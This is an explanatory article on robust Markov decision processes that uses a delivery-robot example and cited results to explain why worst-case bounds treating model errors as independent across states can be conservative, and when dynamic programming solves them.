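# Correlated model errors and the conservatism of worst-case bounds that treat errors as independent

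## What is a worst-case bound for a learned agent, and what does it treat as independent?

A worst-case bound is a lower limit on an agent's performance that holds in every environment the evidence leaves plausible. Such bounds matter most for agents that plan with a learned model, which estimate from data how their actions change the world and use that estimate to look ahead before choosing an action. Every estimate contains errors, and a plan can score well only because of one of them. Researchers in operations research and machine learning address this problem with robust Markov decision processes. Most of their methods allow the model to be wrong in each situation by the worst plausible amount, independently of its errors in other situations. The resulting bound is safe if the true environment is among those considered, but many researchers think it is much too low.

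### The return of a policy and its worst case

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under chance. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action), rewards, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward, and the return of the policy is the same sum from wherever the agent starts:

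$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, P the transition probabilities, and r the reward for moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$.

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel through a front room and then a back room, driving either fast or slowly in each. Each floor has a slipperiness x, where a fast robot topples with probability x and a slow one with probability x/2. The reward is 100 for delivering the parcel and −12 for each room driven slowly, to account for time and battery use. A robot that topples gets no further reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If both floors have slipperiness 0.2, driving fast through both rooms returns 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 57.6. The next best of the four fixed policies, fast in the front room and slow in the back, returns 56.2.

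Nobody knows the slipperiness exactly, of course. Suppose the robot toppled in 20 of 100 fast trial runs in each room. The estimate of 0.2 then has a standard error of 0.04, and an engineer might regard anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as plausible. In a robust MDP the estimate becomes the nominal model, and around it the engineer draws an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains all the transition models that count as plausible (many papers say "uncertainty set"). A policy's score is now its robust return, the lowest return it has anywhere in the set:

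$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P)$$

The planner looks for the policy with the highest such score. With both floors at 0.3, driving fast throughout returns 44.1, while slowing down in the back room returns 46.0. So the robust planner slows down there, which lowers its return by 1.4 points under the nominal model but raises it by 1.9 under the worst one.

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the model in 𝒫 that gives the lowest return. If the true model lies in the set, the true return cannot fall below the robust return. When the set is built from random data, this guarantee holds only with some probability. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy maximising the robust return achieves at least that return with a probability at least as high as the set's coverage, which is the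 probability that the set contains the true model.

### How the model comes to be wrong

Most of the theory addresses model errors caused by scarce data. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) placed a set around the estimated distribution for each state and action. The set's radius is given in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The radius is inversely proportional to the number of times that state and action appear in the data, so more trial runs give a smaller set.

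Error from a wrong model class does not go away this way. If toppling depends on the parcel's weight and the robot's model leaves weight out, another thousand runs with light parcels will only make the engineer more confident in an estimate that is wrong for heavy ones, and wrong in both rooms at once. Another source of error is drift, where the world changes after the data are collected. If someone polishes the floors, a confidence region computed from the old runs does not account for the change.

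### Free errors and linked errors

Given the range from 0.1 to 0.3, the engineer still has to decide which combinations of errors to include in the ambiguity set.

An sa-rectangular set (s for state, a for action) admits all of them. It is a Cartesian product over state-action pairs, $\mathcal{P}=\times_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, so each pair has its own set of plausible transition probabilities, and any combination of one choice per pair is allowed. For the robot, there are four free numbers, the toppling rates for fast and slow driving in the front and back rooms. Some members of the set are odd, such as one in which the robot is more likely to topple in the front room when driving slowly (probability 0.15) than when driving fast (0.1).

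An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal{P}=\times_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$, so errors can be linked across actions in the same state but not across states. The robot now has two free numbers, one slipperiness per room, and driving slowly is always the safer way to cross a given floor. The difference can matter a lot for policies that randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, the first action leads to a good state with an unknown probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. A policy that tosses a fair coin between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If the two actions' errors are treated as independent, the adversary can send both actions to the bad state, and the guarantee drops to zero.

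In a coupled (or non-rectangular) set, the choice in one state restricts the choice in others. For example, the same cleaner might treat both floors the same way, making them equally slippery. Or the cleaner might spread a fixed amount of wax over the two rooms, so that the two slipperiness values always add up to 0.4 and a slicker front floor means a drier back floor. In Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular if combining the front room of any model in the set with the back room of any other always gives a model that is also in the set. Both cleaner sets fail this test. For example, combining a model where both floors are at 0.1 with one where both are at 0.3 gives a model with unequal floors, which the first set excludes.

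The rectangular hull of a coupled set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call it the rectangular extension. They show that the original set lies inside its s-rectangular hull, which lies inside its sa-rectangular hull, and that each enlargement either lowers the worst-case value or leaves it unchanged. In the robot example, if we plot the front room's slipperiness against the back room's, equal floors form the rising diagonal of a square and shared wax forms the falling one. Each diagonal's s-rectangular hull is the whole square, so taking the hull removes the direction of the link, which is the only difference between the two sets.

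| Ambiguity set | Free numbers | Robust return, fast in both rooms | Robust return, fast then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | 4 | 44.1 | 46.0 |
| s-rectangular (the square) | 2 | 44.1 | 46.0 |
| Coupled, equal floors | 1 | 44.1 | 46.0 |
| Coupled, shared wax | 1 | 56.7 | 52.3 |

With equal floors, using the square does not lower the guarantee, because the worst corner of the square is itself a case of equal floors. That corner is impossible with shared wax, so the square puts the guarantee for fast driving 12.6 points too low and makes the planner choose the wrong policy.

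The robot crosses each room once. When an agent returns to the same state, rectangularity in Iyengar's formulation also treats the errors at different visits as independent, because the adversary may pick a new distribution each time. Iyengar thought this might suit road traffic, where delays can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but might not suit data networks, where returns are much faster than changes. He proved that the independence between visits makes no difference for a policy that always treats a state in the same way, because the adversary does best by repeating the same choice. Treating errors in different states as independent can make a difference, as the last row of the table shows.

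### Two meanings of "independent"

Iyengar described rectangularity as "a form of an independence assumption". He meant that the adversary's choice in one place does not limit its choices later. This describes the shape of a set and does not specify how likely any combination of errors is.

His own counterexample uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, reveals at the first step only whether it is green, and reveals its colour at the second. The probabilities at both steps depend on one unknown, the share of blue balls. Rectangularity lets the adversary use one share at the first step and a different share at the second. If the share can be anything from zero to two thirds, the product set contains a model in which the ball is certain to be red, even though exactly a third of the balls are red.

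Statistical independence is a different property. It holds when the errors in different states carry no information about one another, so an engineer who learns that the front floor is worse than estimated has no reason to revise the odds for the back floor. Iyengar seems to switch from one meaning to the other. Just after the urn example, he defends rectangularity for finite-horizon problems by arguing that the sources of ambiguity in different periods are typically independent, which is a claim about the world.

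Free choice does not imply statistical independence. If one sensor with an unknown bias measures both floors, the two estimates always have the same error, so the errors are perfectly correlated. The engineer can still use the whole square as the ambiguity set, and the bound is valid because the square contains every pair of floors that can occur. Most pairs in the square cannot occur in this example, but adding a little separate noise to each reading can make every corner possible while the correlation stays close to one.

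Independent errors, conversely, do not guarantee a rectangular ambiguity set. Grand-Clément remarks that a random vector with independent components has a rectangular support, meaning that its possible values form a product set. But ambiguity sets are usually confidence regions, which leave out improbable values and so need not be rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from such a region. For each action, it contains the transition matrices whose fit to the observed frequencies, summed over all states, stays above a threshold. A matrix that fits badly in one state must fit well in the rest, so the region is a coupled set. To make the computation easy, they then project the region onto each state separately. The projection allows each state as much misfit as if all the others fitted perfectly, and the robust calculation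 lets every state have that full amount at once.

### From Satia and Lave to the complaint of conservatism

Robust MDPs go back to Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). They handled the unknown probabilities in two ways, as a game against an adversary and as a Bayesian problem with a prior distribution. They used the game's best-case and worst-case solutions as upper and lower bounds on the Bayesian return. Their sets of possible transition probabilities were of the kind now called sa-rectangular. Iyengar later complained that they had not explained how to construct such a set.

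Two groups independently closed that gap three decades later. They built ambiguity sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that robust planning takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. The journal versions are Iyengar (2005) and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005). Iyengar took the term "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider and made it the condition that robust dynamic programming depends on. His technical report also includes a trial, which he called preliminary, on random stopping problems with 100 or 200 states. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy lost about 15% of the return under the nominal model, and its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Neither ratio measures the return under the true model, and the trial included only sampling errors, so it could not show what happens when errors have a common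 source.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) named s-rectangular sets in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They also derived a confidence region from an observed history of states and actions, so that the policy attains its worst-case value with a confidence the user chooses beforehand.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) objected in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that uncoupled sets in effect assume that "all parameters take worst possible realization simultaneously", which they said rarely happens in practice. They proposed capping the number of states that may deviate from the nominal model. Later work repeats the criticism. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write of potentially "highly conservative solutions", and *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, treats conservatism as a known drawback of rectangular assumptions.

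The word "rarely" depends on an assumption about probability, however. To justify their cap, Mannor and colleagues assume that the states deviate independently of one another, now in the statistical sense. For example, the robot might have ten rooms, each with a one-in-ten chance that the floor is much worse than estimated. If the errors are independent, all ten floors are bad together once in ten billion cases. But this can happen once in ten cases if a single faulty sensor measured all the floors. The usual argument against letting an adversary choose each error freely therefore depends on statistical independence. That assumption needs checking for a learned model, because all its predictions rely on one training set and one set of sensors.

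The direction of a shared error matters as much as its existence. The bound of 44.1 for fast driving is exact if the two floors are equally slippery, but far too low if a fixed amount of wax is divided between them. If a new polish has raised both floors to 0.4, which is outside the set, the true return is 32.4 and the bound is false. The usefulness of a guarantee that ignores the links between errors therefore depends on which of these situations learned agents face.

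## How far can the bound overstate the danger?

For the robot, the rectangular bound overstated the danger by 12.6 points with shared wax and not at all with equal floors, although the errors are linked in both cases. An even smaller example shows why more clearly.

### Two states and one unknown

An agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and makes one attempt, for a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The probability of success depends on an unknown number p between 0.2 and 0.8.

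Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability p in A and 1 − p in B. The return is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p. But in the rectangular hull each state has its own copy of p, so the adversary can set p to 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2 in both states, so the bound is 0.2, less than half the actual return.

Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability p in both states. The return is p, its worst value is 0.2, and the rectangular bound is again 0.2. The bound doesn't overstate the danger here, even though the two states are linked as tightly as before, with one number still determining both success probabilities.

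The gap therefore arises when errors offset one another, so that a lower return from one state implies a higher return from the other. Linked errors alone are not enough. Offsetting can also be partial. If the agent starts in A 70% of the time, the return in the first case is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is never below 0.38, while the rectangular bound stays at 0.2.

Ignoring the link between errors is also harmless in an example from Goyal and Grand-Clément. Two states share one unknown distribution over next states, but in the hull each state can have its own. If rewards depend only on the present state, the adversary chooses the same distribution for both states, the one with the lowest expected future value, so the extra freedom does not lower the worst-case value. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove, under an added assumption, that the same is true of every coupled set in the literature that dynamic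 programming can solve.

When errors offset each other, treating them as independent can make a planner reject a policy with a better guarantee than the one it chooses. Grand-Clément uses an example with two equally likely starting states and one parameter p between 0 and 1 to show that no single policy need be best for every starting distribution. In the first state, the better action has an expected return of 1 − p. In the second, a safe action has an expected return of 0 and a risky one has an expected return of 2p − 1. Choosing between safe and risky with equal probability in the second state gives an overall expected return of exactly 0.25 for every p, because the two effects of p cancel. If each state has its own copy of p, the bound for this mixed policy falls to −0.25, so the rectangular planner always chooses the safe action, with a guarantee of 0. That guarantee is exact, since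 the safe policy's expected return is 0 when p = 1. Someone who checked only the chosen policy would therefore find no slack in its bound and wouldn't see that the planner had rejected a policy with an expected return of 0.25 for every p.

### Dropping the links on purpose

Researchers in probabilistic verification, who prove properties of systems with unknown probabilities, call the same enlargement "relaxation". They work with parametric Markov chains, which are roughly MDPs with a fixed policy and symbols such as p in place of some probabilities. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) defines the relaxation of such a chain as a copy in which every state has its own version of each parameter. If the relaxed chain satisfies a reachability property, such as a limit on the chance of ever reaching a failure state, so does the original.

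When the relaxed chain is too pessimistic to be conclusive, the usual remedy is to split the parameter's range and bound each piece separately. In the A/B example with offsetting errors, the bound for each piece is 0.5 minus half the piece's width. The full range has width 0.6 and gives a bound of 0.2. Splitting it into halves gives 0.35 for each piece, and splitting it into quarters gives 0.425. As the pieces get smaller, the bound approaches the true value of 0.5 without solving the coupled problem directly.

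Halving the ranges of k parameters produces 2^k pieces, so the computation needed for splitting grows quickly. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) reports that the approach performs excellently in experiments when the links have little influence or when there are at most about 15 parameters. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter results by transforming the chain to reduce the number of links before dropping the rest.

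It would be useful to know in advance whether dropping the links loosens the bound. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) presents a fast test for a related property, whether the chance of reaching a target only rises, or only falls, as a parameter increases. This property does not guarantee an exact bound. For example, the return 0.3 + 0.4p rises steadily with p, but its rectangular bound is 0.18 too low. The bound is exact if increasing p moves the return in the same direction in every state where p occurs, because the adversary then chooses the same end of the range everywhere, and that choice is a possible model.

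### The loss as a weighted sum of errors

With more than two states, the return is a complicated function of the transition probabilities. For small errors, though, it behaves almost like a sum with one term per state. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, prove an exact formula for the difference between two models under the same policy. In terms of returns, it reads

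$$R(\pi,P)-R(\pi,\hat P)=\sum_{s}d_{P}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\hat v(s')\big)$$

Here $\hat P$ is the nominal model, $P$ is another model, $d_P(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ under $P$, and $\hat v$ gives the value of each state under $\hat P$. Each state contributes its expected discounted number of visits times the harm or benefit from the error at each visit.

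The robot example provides a check. The robot drives fast, and both floors have slipperiness 0.3 instead of the nominal 0.2. It visits the front room once, where its probability of toppling rises by 0.1 with 72 points at stake, for an expected loss of 7.2 points. It reaches the back room with probability 0.7, where the same increase applies with 100 points at stake, discounted by 0.9, for an expected loss of 6.3 points. The total is 13.5, exactly the difference between the nominal 57.6 and the worst-case 44.1.

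The formula is not yet linear, because the number of visits depends on the errors too. If we count visits under the nominal model, the back room also contributes 7.2 and the predicted loss is 14.4. With shared wax the two contributions cancel and the predicted loss is zero, where the true loss is 0.9. Both predictions are off by the same 0.9 points, which comes from multiplying the two errors together. To first order, then,

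$$\text{loss}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the error in state i and the weight $w_i$ is the nominal number of visits times the value at stake per unit of error. A weight can be negative, as when a higher p helps.

### A box and a ball

How much the adversary can take now depends on which combinations of errors the ambiguity set allows. Suppose that no single error can exceed b and that there is no other restriction. The plausible errors form a box, the many-dimensional version of the square of floor values. The adversary sets every error to b in the harmful direction:

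$$\max_{|e_i|\le b}\ \sum_i w_ie_i=b\sum_i|w_i|=b\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Alternatively, the engineer may limit the errors jointly, by requiring that the square root of the sum of their squares be at most b. The plausible errors then form a ball. Any one error can still reach b, but only if all the others are zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest loss is

$$\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le b}\ \sum_i w_ie_i=b\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=b\,\lVert w\rVert_2$$

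and the adversary reaches it by making each error proportional to its weight.

The box is the rectangular hull of the ball, so the ratio of the two norms measures how much the box overstates the loss. For the robot, with b = 0.1 and a weight of 72 on each room, the worst-case loss is 14.4 points over the box and 10.2 over the ball. For n states, the ratio is at most √n. It reaches √n when all weights have the same size, so a hundred equally important states give a ratio of 10. The ratio is 1 when only one state has nonzero weight.

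Discounting can limit the ratio further. If an agent moves along a corridor, visiting each state once with the same amount at stake at every step, the weights shrink as 1, γ, γ² and so on. The ratio then never exceeds √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), however long the corridor is. This limit is about 4.4 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 14 for 0.99.

For errors in the rewards, these results are exact if the transitions are known, because the return is then the sum of rewards weighted by discounted visits. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, show that a box of reward errors lowers the return by the visit-weighted sum of the radii, and a ball lowers it by the radius times the 2-norm of the visits. If every state-action pair has the same radius, the box lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, because discounted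 visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The robust planner then chooses the same policy as a planner that ignores the errors, but assigns it a lower value. The ball does change the choice, because it penalises policies that concentrate their visits on a few states.

The comparison so far uses the same b for the box and the ball, which exaggerates the ball's advantage. If 100 errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, their joint size is usually close to 10s, so a ball of radius 2s or 3s would almost never contain the true model. To contain it 95% of the time, the ball needs a radius of about 11.2s, while the box needs to extend only about 3.5s in each direction. With equal weights of 1, the losses are 112s for the ball and 347s for the box, so the box is still worse, but by a factor of about 3 rather than 10.

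### Why volume is a poor measure

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the volume of a ball's rectangular hull exceeds the ball's own volume by a factor exponential in the number of states. Most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, outside the ball, where errors are large in every state at once. Like Mannor and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely, and they conclude that rectangular robust MDPs are overly conservative.

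In a hundred dimensions, replacing a ball of possible errors with the cube around it raises the worst-case loss by a factor of 10 at most, though it adds far more volume. The ball fills 79% of the surrounding square in two dimensions, 0.25% of the cube in ten, and less than one part in 10^69 in a hundred.

The two figures are so far apart because volume measures how many models the hull adds, while a worst-case bound depends only on the worst of them. To first order, the bound depends only on how far the set extends in the direction of the weights. The corner of the box in that direction is √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball is. The other corners add volume without increasing the worst-case loss.

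The A/B example shows that volume is a poor guide to how loose the bound is. If we plot the chance of success in A against the chance in B, both coupled sets are line segments inside a square. Both have zero area, so the hull enlarges both by an infinite factor, yet the bound is exact for one and 0.3 too low for the other. Adding fifty states that the policy never visits would also multiply the volume ratio enormously without changing the return or the bound on it.

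Kumar and colleagues' other results lead to the smaller figure. They show that the ball is a union of boxes, each with its own radius for every state-action pair, and that the loss for each box is a visit-weighted sum of the radii times a measure of how much the values of the next states differ. To first order that measure is the same for every box, so the worst-case loss is proportional to the 2-norm of the visits over the ball and to the 1-norm over the hull. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the pairs it never uses have no weight, and the ratio of the hull's worst-case loss to the ball's is at most the square root of the number of states. Kumar and colleagues also use this structure to compute the worst case over the ball directly.

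Li and colleagues define a measure that fits the question better, the degree of non-rectangularity. For each model in the coupled set, they calculate how much further the return could worsen, to first order, if the adversary could use the hull. The measure is the largest such difference. For the A/B example it is 0.3 when the errors offset and 0 when they do not. It is zero for any s-rectangular set. They introduced it to bound the error of an approximate algorithm, but it is also a reasonable way to judge in advance how much a hull will overstate the danger. They point out that a ball that keeps growing eventually includes every possible transition model. The set of all such models is rectangular, so with very little data the difference between ball and hull disappears.

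### When the errors are random

What remains of the volume argument is the claim that corners are very unlikely. That depends on how the errors are distributed.

Rounded sets are preferable on statistical grounds when the errors come from scarce data. Li and colleagues explain that, for a long record of states and actions, an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the maximum-likelihood estimate is asymptotically the smallest confidence set. This argument covers only sampling noise, not errors from a biased sensor or a missing variable.

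A short calculation shows how much a shared source of error changes. Let n errors each have standard deviation s, and let every pair have correlation c. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of cs², so the standard deviation of the sum is

$$s\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}$$

If the errors all have a weight of 1, this is also the standard deviation of the loss. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645s in the harmful direction one time in twenty. If the box allows each error to be as large as that, then with n = 100 the box bound allows for a loss of about 164s, whatever the correlation is. The table compares this bound with the loss that is actually reached or exceeded one time in twenty.

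| Correlation c | Standard deviation of the summed error | Loss exceeded one time in twenty | Loss allowed for by the box | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | 16s | 164s | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 33s | 54s | 164s | 3 times |
| 1 | 100s | 164s | 164s | none |

Positive correlation brings the actual spread of the summed errors closer to the rectangular worst case. A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to overlook when comparing any two states, yet in a model with a hundred states it more than triples the spread of the sum. Positive correlation also limits how far the bound can overstate the danger. The overstatement factor is √n for independent errors, so it grows without limit as states are added, but with a fixed positive correlation c it never exceeds 1/√c, which is about 3.2 for c = 0.1.

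Unequal weights fit into the same calculation. The variance of the weighted sum is

$$s^2\Big[(1-c)\sum_i w_i^2+c\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

When c = 0, the standard deviation is s times the 2-norm of the weights, as for the ball. When c = 1, it is s times the absolute value of their sum. If all the weights have the same sign, that is the 1-norm, as for the box. Choosing between a ball and a box is therefore partly a guess about how much the errors share a cause.

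The condition about signs is essential. In the first version of the A/B example, the two states share a single unknown, so the errors in p have a correlation of 1, but their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the sum is zero. Likewise, if a biased sensor makes the model too optimistic about half of a hundred equally weighted states and too pessimistic about the other half, the losses cancel completely, but the box still allows for 164s.

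Cancellation of this kind needs the errors to fall into opposing groups. A hundred harmful errors cannot all strongly offset one another, because the variance of their sum would be negative if every pair had a correlation below −1/99. Positive correlations have no such limit, since a single cause can push all hundred errors the same way.

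## Why do most methods let errors vary freely between states?

Most published methods for robust MDPs use product sets mainly for computational reasons, even though a ball describes sampling noise better than a box does and a line describes a single shared unknown better than either. Ordinary planners use dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Dynamic programming can also find the worst case over a product set, one state at a time. But it can give the wrong answer for a general coupled set, and no known method is fast on every problem of that kind.

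### Finding the worst case one state at a time

Suppose again that each of the delivery robot's floors can have any slipperiness from 0.1 to 0.3, whatever the other floor is like. The planner starts with the back room, where 0.3 is the worst value for either speed. Driving fast there is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 points and driving slowly 0.85 × 100 − 12 = 73, so the robot should drive slowly and the back room is worth 73 points. In the front room, driving fast is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 73 = 46.0 points and driving slowly 0.85 × 0.9 × 73 − 12 = 43.8. The planner has now found the best policy and its guarantee of 46.0 points without comparing any combinations of floors.

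This works because the front room's slipperiness can still take any value after the back room's is fixed. If the rooms share wax, a back floor at 0.3 forces the front floor to 0.1. The same calculation would still set both to 0.3 and give 46.0, although driving fast throughout guarantees 56.7.

When an agent can return to a state, one backward pass is not enough, because the values depend on each other. They then have to satisfy an equation. For a fixed policy π and an s-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

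$$v(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)$$

The last bracket is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the minimum runs over the transition probabilities of s alone. For an sa-rectangular set, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)$$

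A planner that is also choosing the policy puts a maximum over the action probabilities π(·|s) in front of either expression.

To solve such an equation, the planner guesses a value for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as its next guess and repeats. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, the results differ by at most γd, because the right-hand side multiplies the guessed values by γ, and taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase the difference. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size.

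It remains to show that the equation's solution is the worst-case value. Grand-Clément shows this for a fixed policy by giving the adversary an MDP. The states are the same, the adversary's actions in state s are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its rewards are the planner's with the sign reversed. A rule for the adversary picks one member of each $\mathcal{P}_s$, and because the set of models is the product of the $\mathcal{P}_s$, every such choice is a model in the set. An ordinary MDP always has a single rule that is best from every starting state. So the set contains a single model that is worst from every starting state, and its values solve the equation.

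With 100 states and two possible sets of transition probabilities in each, the product contains 2^100 models, or about 10^30, but each round only requires comparing two candidates in each state.

### What linking the actions in one state gains

The two equations differ only in where the minimum appears, and this can determine whether there is any guarantee at all. In Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, actions 1 and 2 reach the good state with probabilities p and 1 − p. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reached the good state every time would collect 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74.

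Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1. In the sa-rectangular hull every policy has a bound of 0, but in the s-rectangular set both actions share one p. An agent that picks action 1 with probability x then reaches the good state with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), whose minimum over p is the smaller of x and 1 − x. Choosing x = ½ guarantees half the maximum, 2.37, because the errors in the two actions offset each other. The same cancellation between states A and B is lost in the hull, but an s-rectangular set preserves it as long as the offsetting errors belong to different actions in one state.

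Under the sa-rectangular equation, a randomised choice is worth the weighted average of the actions' separate guarantees. That average never exceeds the best guarantee, so randomising never helps and the planner only has to compare one number per action. Under the s-rectangular equation, the planner has to solve a small zero-sum game in every state, and the solution can be irrational even when every input is a whole number or a simple fraction. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½, the best probability for the first action is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. He also remarks that randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. However, if the uncertainty in a state has d dimensions, some optimal policy randomises between at most d + 1 actions there, so a state with a single unknown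 never requires more than two.

### Which sets can dynamic programming solve?

The answer turns on what Grand-Clément and colleagues call the simultaneous solvability property. Attach an arbitrary number U(s, a, s′) to every possible transition, and for each state s look for a model in the ambiguity set that minimises

$$\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s')$$

The property holds if, for every choice of the numbers U, a single model in the set attains the minimum in all states. The shared-wax set does not have this property. If slipping is harmful in both rooms, the minimum for each room requires a slipperiness of 0.3 in that room, and no model in the set has 0.3 in both.

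Grand-Clément and colleagues proved their theorem for the evaluation of a fixed policy, and Grand-Clément has since given a version that covers the choice of policy. It concerns sets that are compact (closed and bounded) and convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. For these sets, three statements are equivalent:

- The robust Bellman equation gives the best robust return for all rewards, all starting distributions and all discount factors.
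- The simultaneous solvability property holds.
- The set is s-rectangular.

An sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular too, so it qualifies.

The proof is a cycle of implications. To show that s-rectangularity makes the Bellman equation valid, it uses the adversary's MDP and a minimax theorem for the game in each state.

Next, suppose the Bellman equation is valid for all problems, and take any numbers U. Set the discount factor to zero, so that only the next reward counts, and let the agent start in every state with equal probability. Subtracting a suitable constant from U for each state-action pair gives rewards for which choosing all actions equally often is optimal in every state. The Bellman equation then yields the average of the states' separate minima. If this average is the true robust return, some model in the set must attain it. No state can contribute less than its own minimum, so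 under that model every state contributes exactly its minimum, which is simultaneous solvability.

Finally, a convex set with the property must equal its s-rectangular hull. If it were smaller, a flat surface would separate some model in the hull from the set, so some weighted sum of transition probabilities would have a lower minimum over the hull than over the set. But simultaneous solvability makes the two minima equal, because one model in the set minimises every state's share of the sum.

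The theorem's condition "for all rewards" is demanding. The equal-floors set is not s-rectangular, yet dynamic programming gives the exact guarantee of 46.0 for the robot, because slipping harms it in both rooms. The theorem implies only that dynamic programming would not be exact for some other task with the same floors, perhaps one where a slippery back floor helped. It may well be exact for someone with one fixed task, but someone designing a general-purpose algorithm can't count on that. Dynamic programming can also handle some coupled sets under narrower conditions. If rewards do not depend on the next state, it can handle sets in which all transitions are built from a few shared factors, though it gives the same answer as for their hulls, and it can handle some limits on the number of errors if the state also records how many have occurred.

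Product sets also guarantee that one policy is best for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément shows that, with at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only convex compact sets that guarantee this for all rewards and discount factors. With any other convex compact set, the planner may have to know where the agent will start.

A user can still run the robust Bellman equation on a coupled set. Li and colleagues point out that the calculation then returns the solution for the set's s-rectangular hull. This is a valid bound, but the user can't tell from the output how loose it is.

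### How hard is the general problem?

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that even evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard with coupled sets. No fast general algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, and "strongly" means that the problem remains NP-hard even if all the numbers in it are small. The result holds even for convex sets with flat sides, which are among the simplest coupled sets.

A proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of n points and one-way roads has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

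Each point becomes a state, and the adversary chooses the transition probabilities, using only the roads that exist. The agent makes no decisions. It starts at one particular point and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The transition probabilities into each state, like those out of it, must add up to 1, which couples the states. The agent therefore spends the same share of its time in every state that it keeps visiting. There are at most n of these states, so the agent takes at most n steps on average to return to the start.

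Because of discounting, an irregular return time is worth at least as much to the agent as a regular one with the same average. Its return therefore cannot fall below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

and it can equal this value only if the agent comes back after exactly n steps every time. That requires a Hamiltonian cycle. With ten points and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst case is 1.535 if the network has such a cycle and higher if it has none, so anyone who could always compute the worst case exactly could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Without the rule about incoming probabilities, the set would be a product and dynamic programming would solve the problem quickly.

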